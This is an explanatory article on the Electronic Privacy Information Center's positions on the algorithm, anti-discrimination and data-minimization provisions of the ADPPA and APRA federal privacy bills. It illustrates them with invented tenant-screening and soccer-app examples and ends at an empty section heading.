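# EPIC and the algorithm provisions of two federal privacy bills, ADPPA and APRA

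## EPIC, the two bills and what EPIC asked of them

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Washington, D.C. It supported two bills that would have given the United States its first comprehensive federal privacy law: the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024. Both would have limited how companies collect and use personal data, and at least their early versions also had rules for the algorithms that companies run on that data. EPIC also pressed Congress to strengthen both bills, neither of which became law.

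David Banisar, Marc Rotenberg and David Sobel founded EPIC in 1994 as a joint venture between Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the Fund for Constitutional Government, according to History of Information's *Banisar, Rotenberg & Sobel Found the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)*. Its staff bring lawsuits, file briefs in others' cases, obtain government records under the Freedom of Information Act and testify before Congress. EPIC's *About Us* page lists, among other projects, one on AI and human rights that advocates rules for automated decisions. EPIC takes no money from private companies or government agencies, apart from employers' matching gifts and attorneys' fees, according to its archived *Press Kit*. But it is an advocate, and its account of a bill is an argument about that bill, so the summaries by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research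 staff of Congress, are a safer guide to what the two bills would have done.

Most of EPIC's statements below come from Alan Butler, its executive director and president, and Caitriona Fitzgerald, its deputy director. Fitzgerald testified before House subcommittees about ADPPA in 2022 and about a later Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, in 2026.

### Why the United States had no general privacy law

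American privacy law is divided by sector. Congress has passed separate statutes for credit reports, financial institutions, cable subscribers, video rentals and drivers' records, and the Privacy Act of 1974 binds only federal agencies. Data outside the regulated sectors has little protection. For example, as Fitzgerald (2022) told the House subcommittee in *Hearing on Protecting America's Consumers*, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually does not protect what people type into a health app, though many assume it does. HIPAA covers health care providers, health insurers and clearinghouses, and an app maker is generally none of these.

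Outside the sectors, the default is notice and choice, under which a company may use data as it likes if it discloses the use and the person accepts or leaves. In 2022, Fitzgerald gave the example of Flo Health, the developer of a fertility-tracking app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged that Flo had shared users' health information with outside analytics providers, including Facebook and Google, after promising to keep it private. Flo settled, but the FTC had a case only because Flo had made that promise. Fitzgerald argued that if Flo had described the sharing in its privacy policy, no federal law would have expressly prohibited it.

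To illustrate the problem with choice, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, described her 8-year-old son's soccer leagues, each of which requires parents to download a new app to see the schedule. The app has no "disagree" button, so she must accept the terms, including any that let the company train AI systems on her data, or her son misses the games. This is one parent's anecdote, but it shows the weak point well, because a parent can't pick a different app for the league the way a shopper who dislikes one store's terms may find another store.

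States have filled some of the gap. California passed a general privacy statute in 2018, and its voters strengthened it in 2020. By August 2022 Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia also had comprehensive laws, and by June 2026 Fitzgerald counted 22 states. In *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*, the legal scholar Paul Schwartz (2026) contrasts this "explosion" of state statutes with the continuing lack of a federal one. The state laws are not necessarily strong. EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, graded 19 of them and gave eight an F and none an A.

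Part of the reason Congress did not act is that for three decades it mostly left the internet industry to regulate itself. When members did write general bills, they ran into two disputes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) identifies as the obstacles to earlier attempts. One was over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. A federal "floor" lets states go further than the federal rule, while a "ceiling" does not. The other was over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law.

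Before ADPPA, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, had a bill that would have let individuals sue and left stronger state laws in place. A draft that House Republicans released in November 2021 would have overridden state laws and given individuals no right to sue. ADPPA was a compromise that would have let individuals sue, with restrictions, and overridden most state privacy law, with exceptions.

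EPIC had argued for decades that federal law should be a floor. But *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (Fitzgerald and Butler, 2022) noted that no comprehensive bill of that kind had reached a committee vote in either chamber in more than twenty years. Fitzgerald and Butler accepted the trade because they saw no serious prospect of a strong bill without it.

### The path of each bill through Congress

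A bill of this kind normally goes through a subcommittee and then the full committee. Committees hold hearings, where witnesses testify, and markups, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. To become law, the bill must then pass the House and Senate and be signed by the president. Both privacy bills went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither reached a vote of the full House.

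| Step | ADPPA (H.R. 8152) | APRA (H.R. 8818) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hearing | June 14, 2022 | April 17, 2024, on a draft of April 7 |
| Formal introduction | June 21, 2022 | June 25, 2024 |
| Subcommittee markup | June 23, 2022: approval by voice vote | May 23, 2024: approval of a second draft by voice vote |
| Full committee markup | July 20, 2022: approval, 53–2 | Due June 27, 2024; never took place |
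| Formal report to the House | December 30, 2022 | None |
| House vote | None | None |

ADPPA had four sponsors in the House, two from each party. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired the committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, led its minority. Jan Schakowsky chaired the subcommittee, and Gus Bilirakis led its minority. In the Senate, Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, backed the bill. Cantwell, who chaired that committee, did not back it and said it had "major enforcement holes".

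On July 20, 2022, the 58-member House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 in favor of ADPPA (*Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). The committee did not formally report the bill to the House until December 30, according to the legislative tracker kept by Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news outlet. That was a few days before the end of that Congress, when all unfinished bills expire.

Cantwell, who had criticized ADPPA in 2022, wrote APRA with McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee. They first released it as a draft. A second version came out 36 hours before the subcommittee's markup, and members offered no amendments because they had barely had time to read it, according to *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*, a report from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. A third draft followed on June 20. Five days later, McMorris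 Rodgers introduced the bill with the other three House sponsors of ADPPA. By then it had lost its section on civil rights and algorithms, according to *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*, from the law firm Hunton. House leaders called off the full committee's markup with little notice on June 27, the day it was scheduled, and the committee never held it.

### Whose data, and which companies

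The two bills share most of their vocabulary. Both regulate covered data, which is information that identifies, or can reasonably be linked to, a person or a person's device. Sensitive covered data, such as health, biometric, genetic and precise location data, gets stricter protection. ADPPA had sixteen categories of sensitive covered data. APRA would have let the FTC add new categories by regulation.

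The bills applied their basic rules to most companies and nonprofits, and added duties for large data holders, meaning companies above the bills' thresholds for revenue and amount of data. In APRA's first draft, the revenue threshold was $250 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). ADPPA relieved small and medium-sized businesses of some duties, while APRA exempted small businesses entirely.

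### What EPIC asked for in 2022

Fitzgerald testified on June 14, 2022, a week before ADPPA was formally introduced, so its sponsors could still change the draft she was discussing. She praised most of it. Her demands fall into four groups, and in nearly all of them she asked for something the draft lacked.

EPIC first asked the subcommittee to keep the draft's data minimization rule, which limited what data a company may collect and use, whatever its privacy policy says. Fitzgerald wanted companies to use data to deliver what the customer had asked for and to delete it once that purpose was over. She argued that businesses would also benefit, because they would have a clear standard for designing their systems and thieves cannot steal data that a company never collected. EPIC also wanted a duty of loyalty, which would oblige companies to act in the best interest of the people whose data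 they hold. The version that the committee approved in July had a section called "Duty of Loyalty", but the section was a list of specific requirements. The bill had no general ban on harmful uses of data like the one Cantwell had proposed in her own bill.

Second, Fitzgerald asked for strict limits on the collection, use and transfer of sensitive data. Her examples were mostly about location. A Catholic news site had used cellphone data to show that a senior church official regularly used a gay dating app, and he resigned. The Centers for Disease Control had paid the data broker SafeGraph $420,000 for a year of location records covering tens of millions of Americans. She added that ordinary records, such as purchases and searches, become sensitive once a company uses them to infer someone's health, religion or finances. Such inferences are harder to legislate for, because a list of sensitive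 categories won't catch them all.

Fitzgerald complained that companies and public agencies use automated systems to decide on jobs, housing, credit and insurance, usually without being required to check for bias first. She cited reporting by the news outlet The Markup on PowerSchool, whose software gave teachers graduation risk scores for pupils as early as seventh grade, based partly on signs of family wealth such as eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. Such a score makes no mention of race, but it would have a disparate impact if it disadvantaged one racial group more than others. Disparate impact is unequal harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

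ADPPA included two kinds of review for such systems. An algorithmic impact assessment is a company's written study of the harms its algorithm may cause and the steps it takes to reduce them. An algorithm design evaluation is a review of an algorithm's design and training data before the company starts using the algorithm. Fitzgerald supported both, but warned that the assessments could turn into "box-checking exercises". She wanted companies to explain how they developed each algorithm, what data they trained it on and what they expected it to do.

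Her last demand, and the one she covered in the most detail, was strong enforcement by the FTC, the states and individuals. The FTC can generally fine only companies that have already broken an order or a specific trade rule, so she welcomed the draft's power to seek penalties for a first violation. EPIC would have preferred a separate data protection agency, but it accepted a new bureau inside the FTC, provided that Congress funded it. Fitzgerald also asked Congress to let the FTC write detailed regulations on more of the bill, including data minimization.

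For individuals, she asked for statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a court can award without proof of financial loss. The financial loss from a leaked viewing history, for example, is hard to measure, so the Video Privacy Protection Act sets damages at $2,500. ADPPA did not include statutory damages, and individuals who sued under it could obtain only actual damages, court orders and legal costs. EPIC also made a smaller request, that the bill let specialized state privacy agencies enforce the law along with attorneys general. The July version did so and named California's agency.

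EPIC backed the bill despite these reservations. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that ADPPA gave Congress "the best opportunity it has had in decades" to stop abuses of personal data, and she and Butler said so again after the committee's vote.

### A more guarded response to APRA

Four days after the APRA draft came out, Butler and Fitzgerald gave their first reaction in *Experts Provide Early Analysis of the American Privacy Rights Act* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2024), a collection of expert comments. They did not endorse the draft. They wrote that a strong federal law was still a top priority, but that "the landscape has shifted significantly since 2022". States had passed strong laws in the meantime, which raised the standard a federal law had to meet. They also saw weaknesses in enforcement. Individuals could not sue over violations of the data minimization rules, overriding state law could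 disrupt the work of California's privacy agency, and the FTC's new bureau would need substantial funding and stronger tools.

EPIC's letter to the committee's leaders on April 17 was warmer. In it EPIC (2024) called APRA "significant progress", praised its data minimization rules and said again that Congress had its best opportunity in decades. That phrase was already familiar, since Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers had used nearly the same words to announce the draft. More importantly, EPIC said that APRA should override state laws only if it was stronger than the current ones and would stay useful as technology changed. Butler and Fitzgerald had set the same test for ADPPA in 2022 and said that ADPPA met it. EPIC did not say that about APRA in April 2024. In *APRA Discussion Draft Advanced by House Subcommittee* (2024), after the subcommittee's vote in May, EPIC commended the members for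 their work and promised to keep working with Congress to strengthen the draft.

### Three questions to put to a privacy bill

EPIC's demands and its test for overriding state law can be boiled down to three questions, which work for any bill of this type:

1. Does the bill forbid companies to use data in ways that discriminate, including by disparate impact, and does it make them examine their algorithms for such harm?
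2. Does it limit what companies may collect and use, or can a company still do as it likes once it has disclosed the practice?
3. Are those protections, together with the means of enforcing them, worth more than the state laws that the bill would override?

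## Checking the rules on discrimination and algorithms

In this invented example, a tenant-screening company uses a machine-learning model to score rental applications for landlords. In one city, it scores 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups and approves 600 from group A (60%) and 420 from group B (42%). The model's inputs don't include race. The company has $400 million in annual revenue and holds data on 8 million people, including Social Security numbers for most of them.

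Both bills addressed that gap by banning discriminatory uses of data and separately requiring companies to study their algorithms. A company could violate either requirement without violating the other.

### The ban on discriminatory uses of data

Section 207 of ADPPA would have barred companies from using covered data in a way that discriminates by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability when people seek goods or services, or that "otherwise makes unavailable" their equal enjoyment on any of those grounds. The list did not include age or income. This text is printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the report that went to the House that December. Section 113 of APRA's second draft used almost the same words.

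Nobody at the screening company meant to treat group B worse, so the question is whether the law covers disparate impact. EPIC read ADPPA's ban as covering it, in a chart that Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), an advocacy group that opposed the bill, reprinted with its own replies. But the words "disparate impact" appear only in the bill's list of what an impact assessment must cover, not in the ban itself.

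The phrase "otherwise makes unavailable" is probably the best support for EPIC's reading. The Fair Housing Act has a very similar phrase, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 2015 when it held that the Act covers disparate impact. A company could reply that discrimination "on the basis of" race implies intent. The committee's report described the ban only as consistent with current Supreme Court precedent, which leaves room for both arguments.

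Neither section sets a number at which a gap becomes a disparate impact. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule: a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The screening model fails that test, because 42 divided by 60 is 0.70. Group B would need an approval rate of at least 48% to pass. But the rule is for hiring, and even there a failure doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Courts in disparate impact cases normally also consider whether the company has a good reason for its criteria and whether other criteria would work as well with less harm.

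Both bills exempted self-testing to prevent or reduce unlawful discrimination. The screening company can't calculate the 60% and 42% without knowing or estimating applicants' race, and the exemption would have let it process that data without risking a violation. ADPPA also exempted "diversifying" a pool of applicants, participants or customers, such as by advertising apartments in neighborhoods that send few applications. APRA changed the word to "expanding" and added an exemption for choosing participants in market research. Neither ban applied to private clubs.

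Anti-discrimination laws already cover housing, employment and credit, although MacCleery (2024), in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, called their standards poorly enforced. The ban would therefore have added the most protection in other sectors. It would have given job seekers only limited protection, because ADPPA's definition of covered data excluded information that an employer collects from applicants solely for hiring.

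ADPPA let individuals sue over a breach of the ban, but not over a missing or careless impact assessment. The FTC also had to pass evidence of a suspected breach to any federal agency with the power to act on it. In the housing example, that agency would be the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

### Impact assessments under ADPPA

ADPPA defines a covered algorithm as one that uses machine learning, natural language processing, other AI techniques or something of "similar or greater complexity", and that makes a decision or helps a person make one. The screening model therefore counts even if the landlord has the final say. A simple rule that rejects everyone with a credit score below 620 might not count, though it could produce the same gap.

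ADPPA required impact assessments only from large data holders, which it defined as companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue, covered data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive covered data on more than 200,000. The screening company meets all three conditions. Its algorithm also had to pose a "consequential risk of harm". The bill did not define this phrase, but the FTC could let companies leave out low-risk algorithms. The first assessment was due within two years of the bill becoming law, and another was due every year after that.

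For the screening company, an assessment had to include:

- how it designed the model, and the methods it used
- the model's purpose and proposed uses
- the data that goes into the model, such as income and eviction records, and any data used for training
- the outputs, such as a score and a recommendation to the landlord
- whether the model is necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- what the company has done or will do to reduce potential harms, including harms to minors, unfair access to housing, and disparate impact by protected trait or political party registration

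The last item matters most to group B. Suppose the company finds that much of the gap comes from eviction cases that courts later dismissed. It removes those records from the model, and the approval rates become 61% and 51%. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and the company describes the change in its assessment. However, nothing on the list expressly required it to calculate approval rates by race, so a company could write something under every heading without reporting the original 60% and 42%.

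The company could carry out the assessment itself. It then had 30 days to send the assessment to the FTC, and had to give it to Congress on request. The company could keep trade secrets out of anything it published, and publishing a summary was optional, so a rejected applicant might never see any of the assessment. If the FTC had information only from these filings, it could use that information to enforce ADPPA or existing consent orders, and for little else. The FTC also had to study the filings and report to Congress on good practice.

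### Design evaluations under ADPPA

Design evaluations applied to more companies than impact assessments did. A company of any size that knowingly developed a covered algorithm to help make a "consequential decision" had to evaluate it before putting it into use. A startup with $5 million in revenue that built the same screening model would have to do a design evaluation but not an impact assessment.

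The developer had to examine the algorithm's design, structure and inputs, including its training data, to reduce the risk of the same harms. For the screening model, this might mean checking whether landlords' past decisions, used as training data, reflect discrimination, or whether an applicant's ZIP code stands in for race. The evaluation also had to go to the FTC within 30 days, but unlike the impact assessment, it was not required every year.

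ADPPA did not list the contents of a design evaluation or define "consequential decision". *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, from the blog The Nexus of Privacy, dismissed the requirement as too vague to have much effect.

### What APRA changed

APRA's first draft, from April 2024, reused ADPPA's approach to covered algorithms and civil rights, according to IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI*. Assessments still depended on a "consequential risk of harm", according to Inside Privacy's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 Could Potentially* (2024). The second draft, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), changed much more.

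| | ADPPA, as reported | APRA, second draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger for an impact assessment | Consequential risk of harm | Use of the algorithm to make a consequential decision |
| Timing | Annual | On deployment and annual |
| Who carries it out | The company | The company or a certified independent auditor |
| Where it goes | FTC | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) |
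| Contents of a design evaluation | No list | Purpose, method, inputs and outputs, training and testing, potential harms and steps to reduce them |
| Opt-out from the algorithm | None | Yes, in favor of a human decision |

Some of the new requirements were stricter. The screening company would have had to explain why its data was representative and appropriate. Where relevant, it would also have had to give metrics for the model's performance and describe how it monitored the model in use. Developers would have had to give large data holders the information they needed for their own assessments, which would have helped a national landlord that buys its model from someone else.

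Other changes weakened the duties. The first draft listed five kinds of harm, two of which mentioned disparate impact. The second draft removed the list, as R Street's *Analyzing the Latest Changes to the American Privacy Rights Act* pointed out. Companies would still have to consider harm "on the basis of protected characteristics", a vaguer instruction. They would also send their filings to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that mainly advises on telecommunications policy, instead of the FTC, which can take companies to court.

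An auditor had to be someone who had not helped to build or use the algorithm and had no financial interest in a company that did. A company that hired such an auditor did not have to file the assessment. It only had to certify to the NTIA that the audit had taken place and keep the auditor's report for five years. Congress could still request the assessment, but a company that wanted to keep an embarrassing finding out of the government's files would have had a reason to hire an independent auditor.

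A separate section, 114, contained the opt-out. It required a company using an algorithm to make or help make a consequential decision to notify each person, explain how the algorithm worked in the decision and let the person choose a human decision-maker instead. The company could refuse if a human decision was demonstrably impracticable for technical reasons or prohibitively costly, but had to explain why. The first draft had let people opt out entirely, according to R Street. A rejected applicant from group B would have gained a second chance at an apartment, though a person reading the same eviction records might well have reached the same decision.

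### EPIC's evidence for these rules

In her June 2022 testimony, Fitzgerald relied heavily on evidence about face recognition. She cited a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, which found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a non-white person than for a white one. When systems searched for one face among many, Black women had higher rates of false matches, which could lead to false accusations. She also cited a 2018 test of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photo. The error rate was 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men.

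These studies are strong evidence that companies should test their systems before selling them. But the figure of 100 describes the worst cases, and the algorithms NIST tested varied widely. The figure also concerns accuracy, whereas the screening model might predict missed rent equally well for both groups and still approve them at different rates. ADPPA did not cover government agencies, so it would not have governed a police department's decision to act on a false match.

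The school software cases are closer to what the ban covered. Besides PowerSchool's graduation risk scores, Fitzgerald described Naviance, a college-application program used by about two-thirds of American high school students. The Markup had obtained contracts showing that several universities used it to aim recruitment ads only at white students. Because race was the criterion, no statistical test is needed to show discrimination. The universities she named are public, so ADPPA did not cover them, but it did cover the company that ran the ads.

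EPIC worried that assessments would become box-checking exercises. Fitzgerald cited the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that many companies had already reduced the privacy assessments required by European law to little more than checkbox forms.

By the end of July, the bill required most of the detail she had asked for about how companies developed and trained their algorithms. A markup amendment added the statement of purpose, the detailed description of data and the assessment of necessity and proportionality, according to the National Law Review. The FTC would have learned much more from EPIC's additions about how a company built its model, but they would not by themselves have made the company measure the gap between groups A and B.

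### Too weak, or too strong?

The blog The Nexus of Privacy argued that ADPPA's assessments would do little because companies would assess themselves. It reported that an earlier version required outside auditors or researchers and that the committee's version dropped that requirement. It also called for a right to opt out of automated decisions and protection for whistleblowers, who are often the only people outside management able to see how an algorithm works. APRA's second draft later included the opt-out and made outside auditors optional.

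The blog's complaint that the bill exempted government contractors and other service providers is less convincing. ADPPA expressly included service providers in its definition of a large data holder and in the duty to do design evaluations. In its chart, EPIC also treated government contractors as service providers that the bill regulated.

Californians for Consumer Privacy compared ADPPA with California's law and made two main objections to the bill's algorithm rules. ADPPA required impact assessments only from large data holders, while the group said California's risk assessments covered all businesses. ADPPA also gave people no right to opt out of automated decisions or profiling, which California's law provided for.

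In its chart, EPIC rated ADPPA as more protective than California's privacy law on assessments because ADPPA's assessments focused on bias and supported its ban on discrimination. The California law had no such ban, and the state's general civil rights statute covered only intentional discrimination. EPIC agreed that California's law was stronger on the opt-out but said ADPPA would not override that right. Californians for Consumer Privacy replied that EPIC had understated the right by writing that the state's privacy agency "can" issue rules on it, when the statute used "shall".

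Both sides had valid arguments. The assessments left out many companies that could do serious harm, though the design evaluations covered some of them. California's law also had size thresholds. The lack of an opt-out was a real gap in ADPPA, but in 2022 California's opt-out depended on regulations that the agency had not yet written, while ADPPA's ban would have been in the statute.

The group also argued that price discrimination is tied to race because wealth is tied to race. It gave the example of a phone plan that costs $75 less a month if the customer lets the carrier sell their location. Neither a ban on racial discrimination nor an assessment of algorithms addresses this kind of pricing very well, and the group preferred California's rule against coercive financial incentives.

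Other critics thought the rules went too far. *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued that APRA's first draft would have imposed race and gender quotas on algorithms. The concern is that a company afraid of being sued over unequal results will simply make the results equal. The screening company could do so by approving another 180 applicants from group B, whatever their scores.

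Neither bill required equal results, and a company could presumably have defended criteria it had good reason to use. But the ban didn't spell out that defense or set a numerical threshold, so a cautious company might well have aimed for near-equal rates. According to the post, publicity about quotas forced the drafters to drop much of the disputed language in May.

### The June 2024 deletion

A month later the sponsors dropped the rest. The third draft of APRA had no ban on discriminatory uses of data, no impact assessments and no design evaluations, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). It also omitted the opt-out from consequential decisions, as Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) reported. This version would not have required the screening company to examine its model for bias, though the Fair Housing Act would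 still have applied.

Civil rights groups had supported these bills largely because of the section that was now missing. EPIC had told Congress in 2022 that such provisions were "vital to protecting the public". At the first ADPPA hearing, Brody (2022), speaking for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had told Congress that "privacy rights are civil rights". More than 50 groups now wrote to the committee, demanding that it restore the protections before moving the bill forward.

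Free Press, a media advocacy group, argued in *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards* (2024) that a company can collect data for a necessary purpose and still use it to discriminate. This answers a point that supporters of the new draft could argue, that limits on data collection would prevent much of the harm anyway. In the tenant-screening example, a landlord legitimately needs to know an applicant's income and rental history, and those may be the records that produce the gap.

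### Where these duties stand in 2026

Similar duties now exist mainly in state law. Of the 22 states with comprehensive privacy laws, 19 require data protection assessments, in which a company weighs the benefits of a risky use of data against the possible harm. These assessments are usually broader than ADPPA's algorithmic assessments but less detailed about the algorithm. Some of the laws, including Virginia's, list unlawful disparate impact from profiling among the risks to consider.

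California's rules on automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including decisions about housing, have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They must give notice, explain the technology on request and offer an opt-out, with exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. If landlords genuinely review each application and treat the score as one factor, the rules may not cover the screening model, but ADPPA's definition would have included it.

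Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was closer to section 207. As passed, it required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions and to carry out annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis urged legislators to revise it when he signed it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Its terms have been in dispute from the beginning, so the current text is worth checking before relying on the Act.

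The *SECURE Data Act* (2026) does not require data protection assessments. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, has put rules on discrimination, algorithm evaluations and impact assessments in a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*.

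## Checking the limits on data collection

Data minimization limits what a company can collect, while the rules on discrimination and algorithms apply to data it already has. If a company never collects someone's location, it can't put that location into a profile, a credit score or the training data for a model. This is largely why EPIC treats minimization as the central test of a privacy bill. When the APRA draft came out in April 2024, Butler and Fitzgerald wrote in Hendrix and Lennett's collection that they would focus on "the strength of the data minimization rules" and on whether anyone could enforce them.

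In 2022, Fitzgerald described how data gets from a web page to an algorithm. The Markup had found Facebook's tracking pixel, a piece of code that links visits to Facebook profiles, on a third of the websites it surveyed. The Mayo Clinic's site recorded health information that people typed into appointment forms, even if they never submitted the forms. Data brokers combine records like these into profiles, and companies feed some of the profiles into algorithms that set interest rates or reject job applicants. Health insurers had used car ownership and property records to predict people's health.

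A right to delete data does less to prevent this, because each person has to find each company and ask. But minimization doesn't help much when a company needs the data, as in the tenant-screening example.

### Four versions of the rule

| Rule | Operative words | What the data must be necessary for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADPPA, section 101: all covered data | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" | A product or service the person requested, or one of 17 listed purposes |
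| ADPPA, section 102: collection and use of sensitive covered data | "strictly necessary" | The requested product or service, or one of 14 of those purposes |
| APRA, first draft: all covered data | "necessary, proportionate, and limited" | The requested product or service, or a listed purpose |
| SECURE Data Act, section 3(a): collection of personal data | "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" | Any purpose the company has disclosed |

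The last column, which shows who chooses the acceptable purposes, matters more than the adjectives. ADPPA and APRA list those purposes in the bills themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in April, lets each company write its own list.

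The bills also differ in how much they rely on consent for sensitive data. The ADPPA draft that Fitzgerald discussed in June 2022 required consent as well as minimization. The committee's version replaced consent with a strict necessity test for collecting and using sensitive data, but required consent for most transfers to third parties. APRA's first draft dropped "strictly necessary" and required consent to transfer sensitive data to third parties and to collect or use biometric and genetic data.

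### A soccer app under ADPPA

Fitzgerald's complaint about her son's soccer apps can serve as a test case, with some invented details. Suppose an app shows a parent the schedule of an 8-year-old's team. It also records the precise location of the parent's phone all day, sells the records to a data broker and uses them to train an AI model. The parent tapped "accept" on the terms when installing the app. The company has 300,000 users and $60 million in annual revenue, which makes it large enough for all three bills to apply.

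Under ADPPA, the company could have collected the boy's name and team without asking for consent. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's text classifies as sensitive any information about someone the company knows is under 17, but the company can't show a team's schedule in its app without knowing the team.

Under ADPPA, the company could not have collected the phone's location, even with the parent's consent. The bill counted location as sensitive if it was accurate to within 1,850 feet, and showing a schedule doesn't require it. If the app also gave directions to the field, it could probably have used the phone's location during the drive, but not for the rest of the day.

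Selling location data to a broker required consent, and tapping "accept" on the terms would not have counted. The company had to ask separately, and the option to refuse had to be as prominent as the option to accept and take no more steps. It's unclear whether valid consent would have been enough. Section 101 also limited transfers, and selling data to a broker was not one of its 17 permitted purposes. But section 102 applied "notwithstanding section 101", so the company could have argued that consent was all it needed to sell location data it had lawfully collected for directions.

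ADPPA's list of purposes did not mention AI training, but it let companies use data they had lawfully collected to "develop, maintain, repair, or enhance" the product they had collected it for. A model that predicts rained-out games for the same app might have qualified, if the company could show that the boy's data was strictly necessary for it. A model built to sell to retailers would not have qualified. Many other cases would have been unclear, such as a general chatbot later added to the app. The company could not have used the all-day location records for any model, because it had no right to collect them.

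### The same app under APRA

APRA's first draft would also have barred the all-day tracking, because scheduling doesn't require it. The draft classified precise location and information about people under 17 as sensitive, according to the Congressional Research Service, but dropped the stricter standard for collecting such data.

The company would have needed the parent's express consent to sell the location data. Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in Hendrix and Lennett's collection that the draft did not make clear whether consent applied in addition to the minimization rule or instead of it. Consent would have been enough if it replaced the rule, but if both applied, the company could not have sold the data at all, because the sale has nothing to do with soccer schedules. The company could have used data for AI training only if the training was necessary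 for the schedule service or for a purpose on APRA's list.

APRA was stricter in one respect because its minimization rule would also have bound service providers, such as a firm the app maker hired to analyze its data.

### The same app under the SECURE Data Act

If the company's privacy notice lists developing new technology and selling to partners as uses of location data, both become disclosed purposes. Section 3(a) limits collection only to what those purposes require, and selling location data requires collecting it.

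The bill does require consent for sensitive data, including precise location. It defines consent as a clear act that is "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". A parent could argue that tapping "accept" on a long list of terms is none of these. But in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald objected that the bill, unlike many state laws, doesn't rule out consent through general terms. It also doesn't require a separate request for unnecessary uses or ban manipulative designs. The company would therefore have a much better chance of defending that tap as consent than it would under ADPPA.

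The company would also have to disclose the sale and let the parent opt out, and it could not withhold the schedule from a parent who did. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that a consumer's only choice is to avoid the service. That overstates the problem for data sales, and she acknowledged the opt-out elsewhere in her testimony, but many parents will never look for it.

Her criticism is stronger on AI training, which has no separate opt-out. Under Section 11 of the SECURE Data Act, nothing in the bill restricts the use of personal data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". ADPPA's similar exception covered only the product for which the company had collected the data. Without that limit, the company could argue that it may train any model on the parent's location, perhaps even without consent. It's unclear whether training a model for sale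 counts as "internal research".

The bill may also protect the boy's details less than ADPPA would have. Its definition of sensitive data includes data "collected from" a child, while ADPPA covered information about a known minor. If the parent types in the boy's name and team, those details may count as ordinary data.

The law firm K&L Gates took a more favorable view in *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), describing the minimization rule as curbing excessive collection and unexpected secondary uses. Section 3(b) partly supports this view, because it requires consent for a use that is incompatible with the disclosed purposes. An app that had disclosed only scheduling could not start selling data without consent. However, a company can avoid the consent requirement by disclosing more purposes at the start. Fitzgerald (2026), in *America needs a strong privacy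 law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*, argued that the rule therefore encourages companies to list as many purposes as possible, in the broadest terms.

She gave the example of a notice that TikTok showed users in January 2026, which they had to accept to keep using the app. It covered new kinds of location data, but said TikTok would collect them "with your permission". The example is therefore better evidence that TikTok forced users to accept its terms than that it forced them to let it track their location.

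Some Republicans also doubted that online consent means much. At the June 2026 hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes". Representative Kat Cammack of Florida wanted a "blatant opt-in" before companies share people's data.

### What EPIC found missing

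In the soccer example, the general duty of loyalty that EPIC wanted in ADPPA would have mattered most for the sale of location data. A parent might validly consent to the sale, but a company that had to act in the family's best interest would struggle to justify selling a record of where the family goes.

EPIC was concerned that individuals could not sue under APRA over violations of its data minimization rules. A parent who discovered the all-day tracking could only have complained to the FTC or a state attorney general.

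### Objections to the rules

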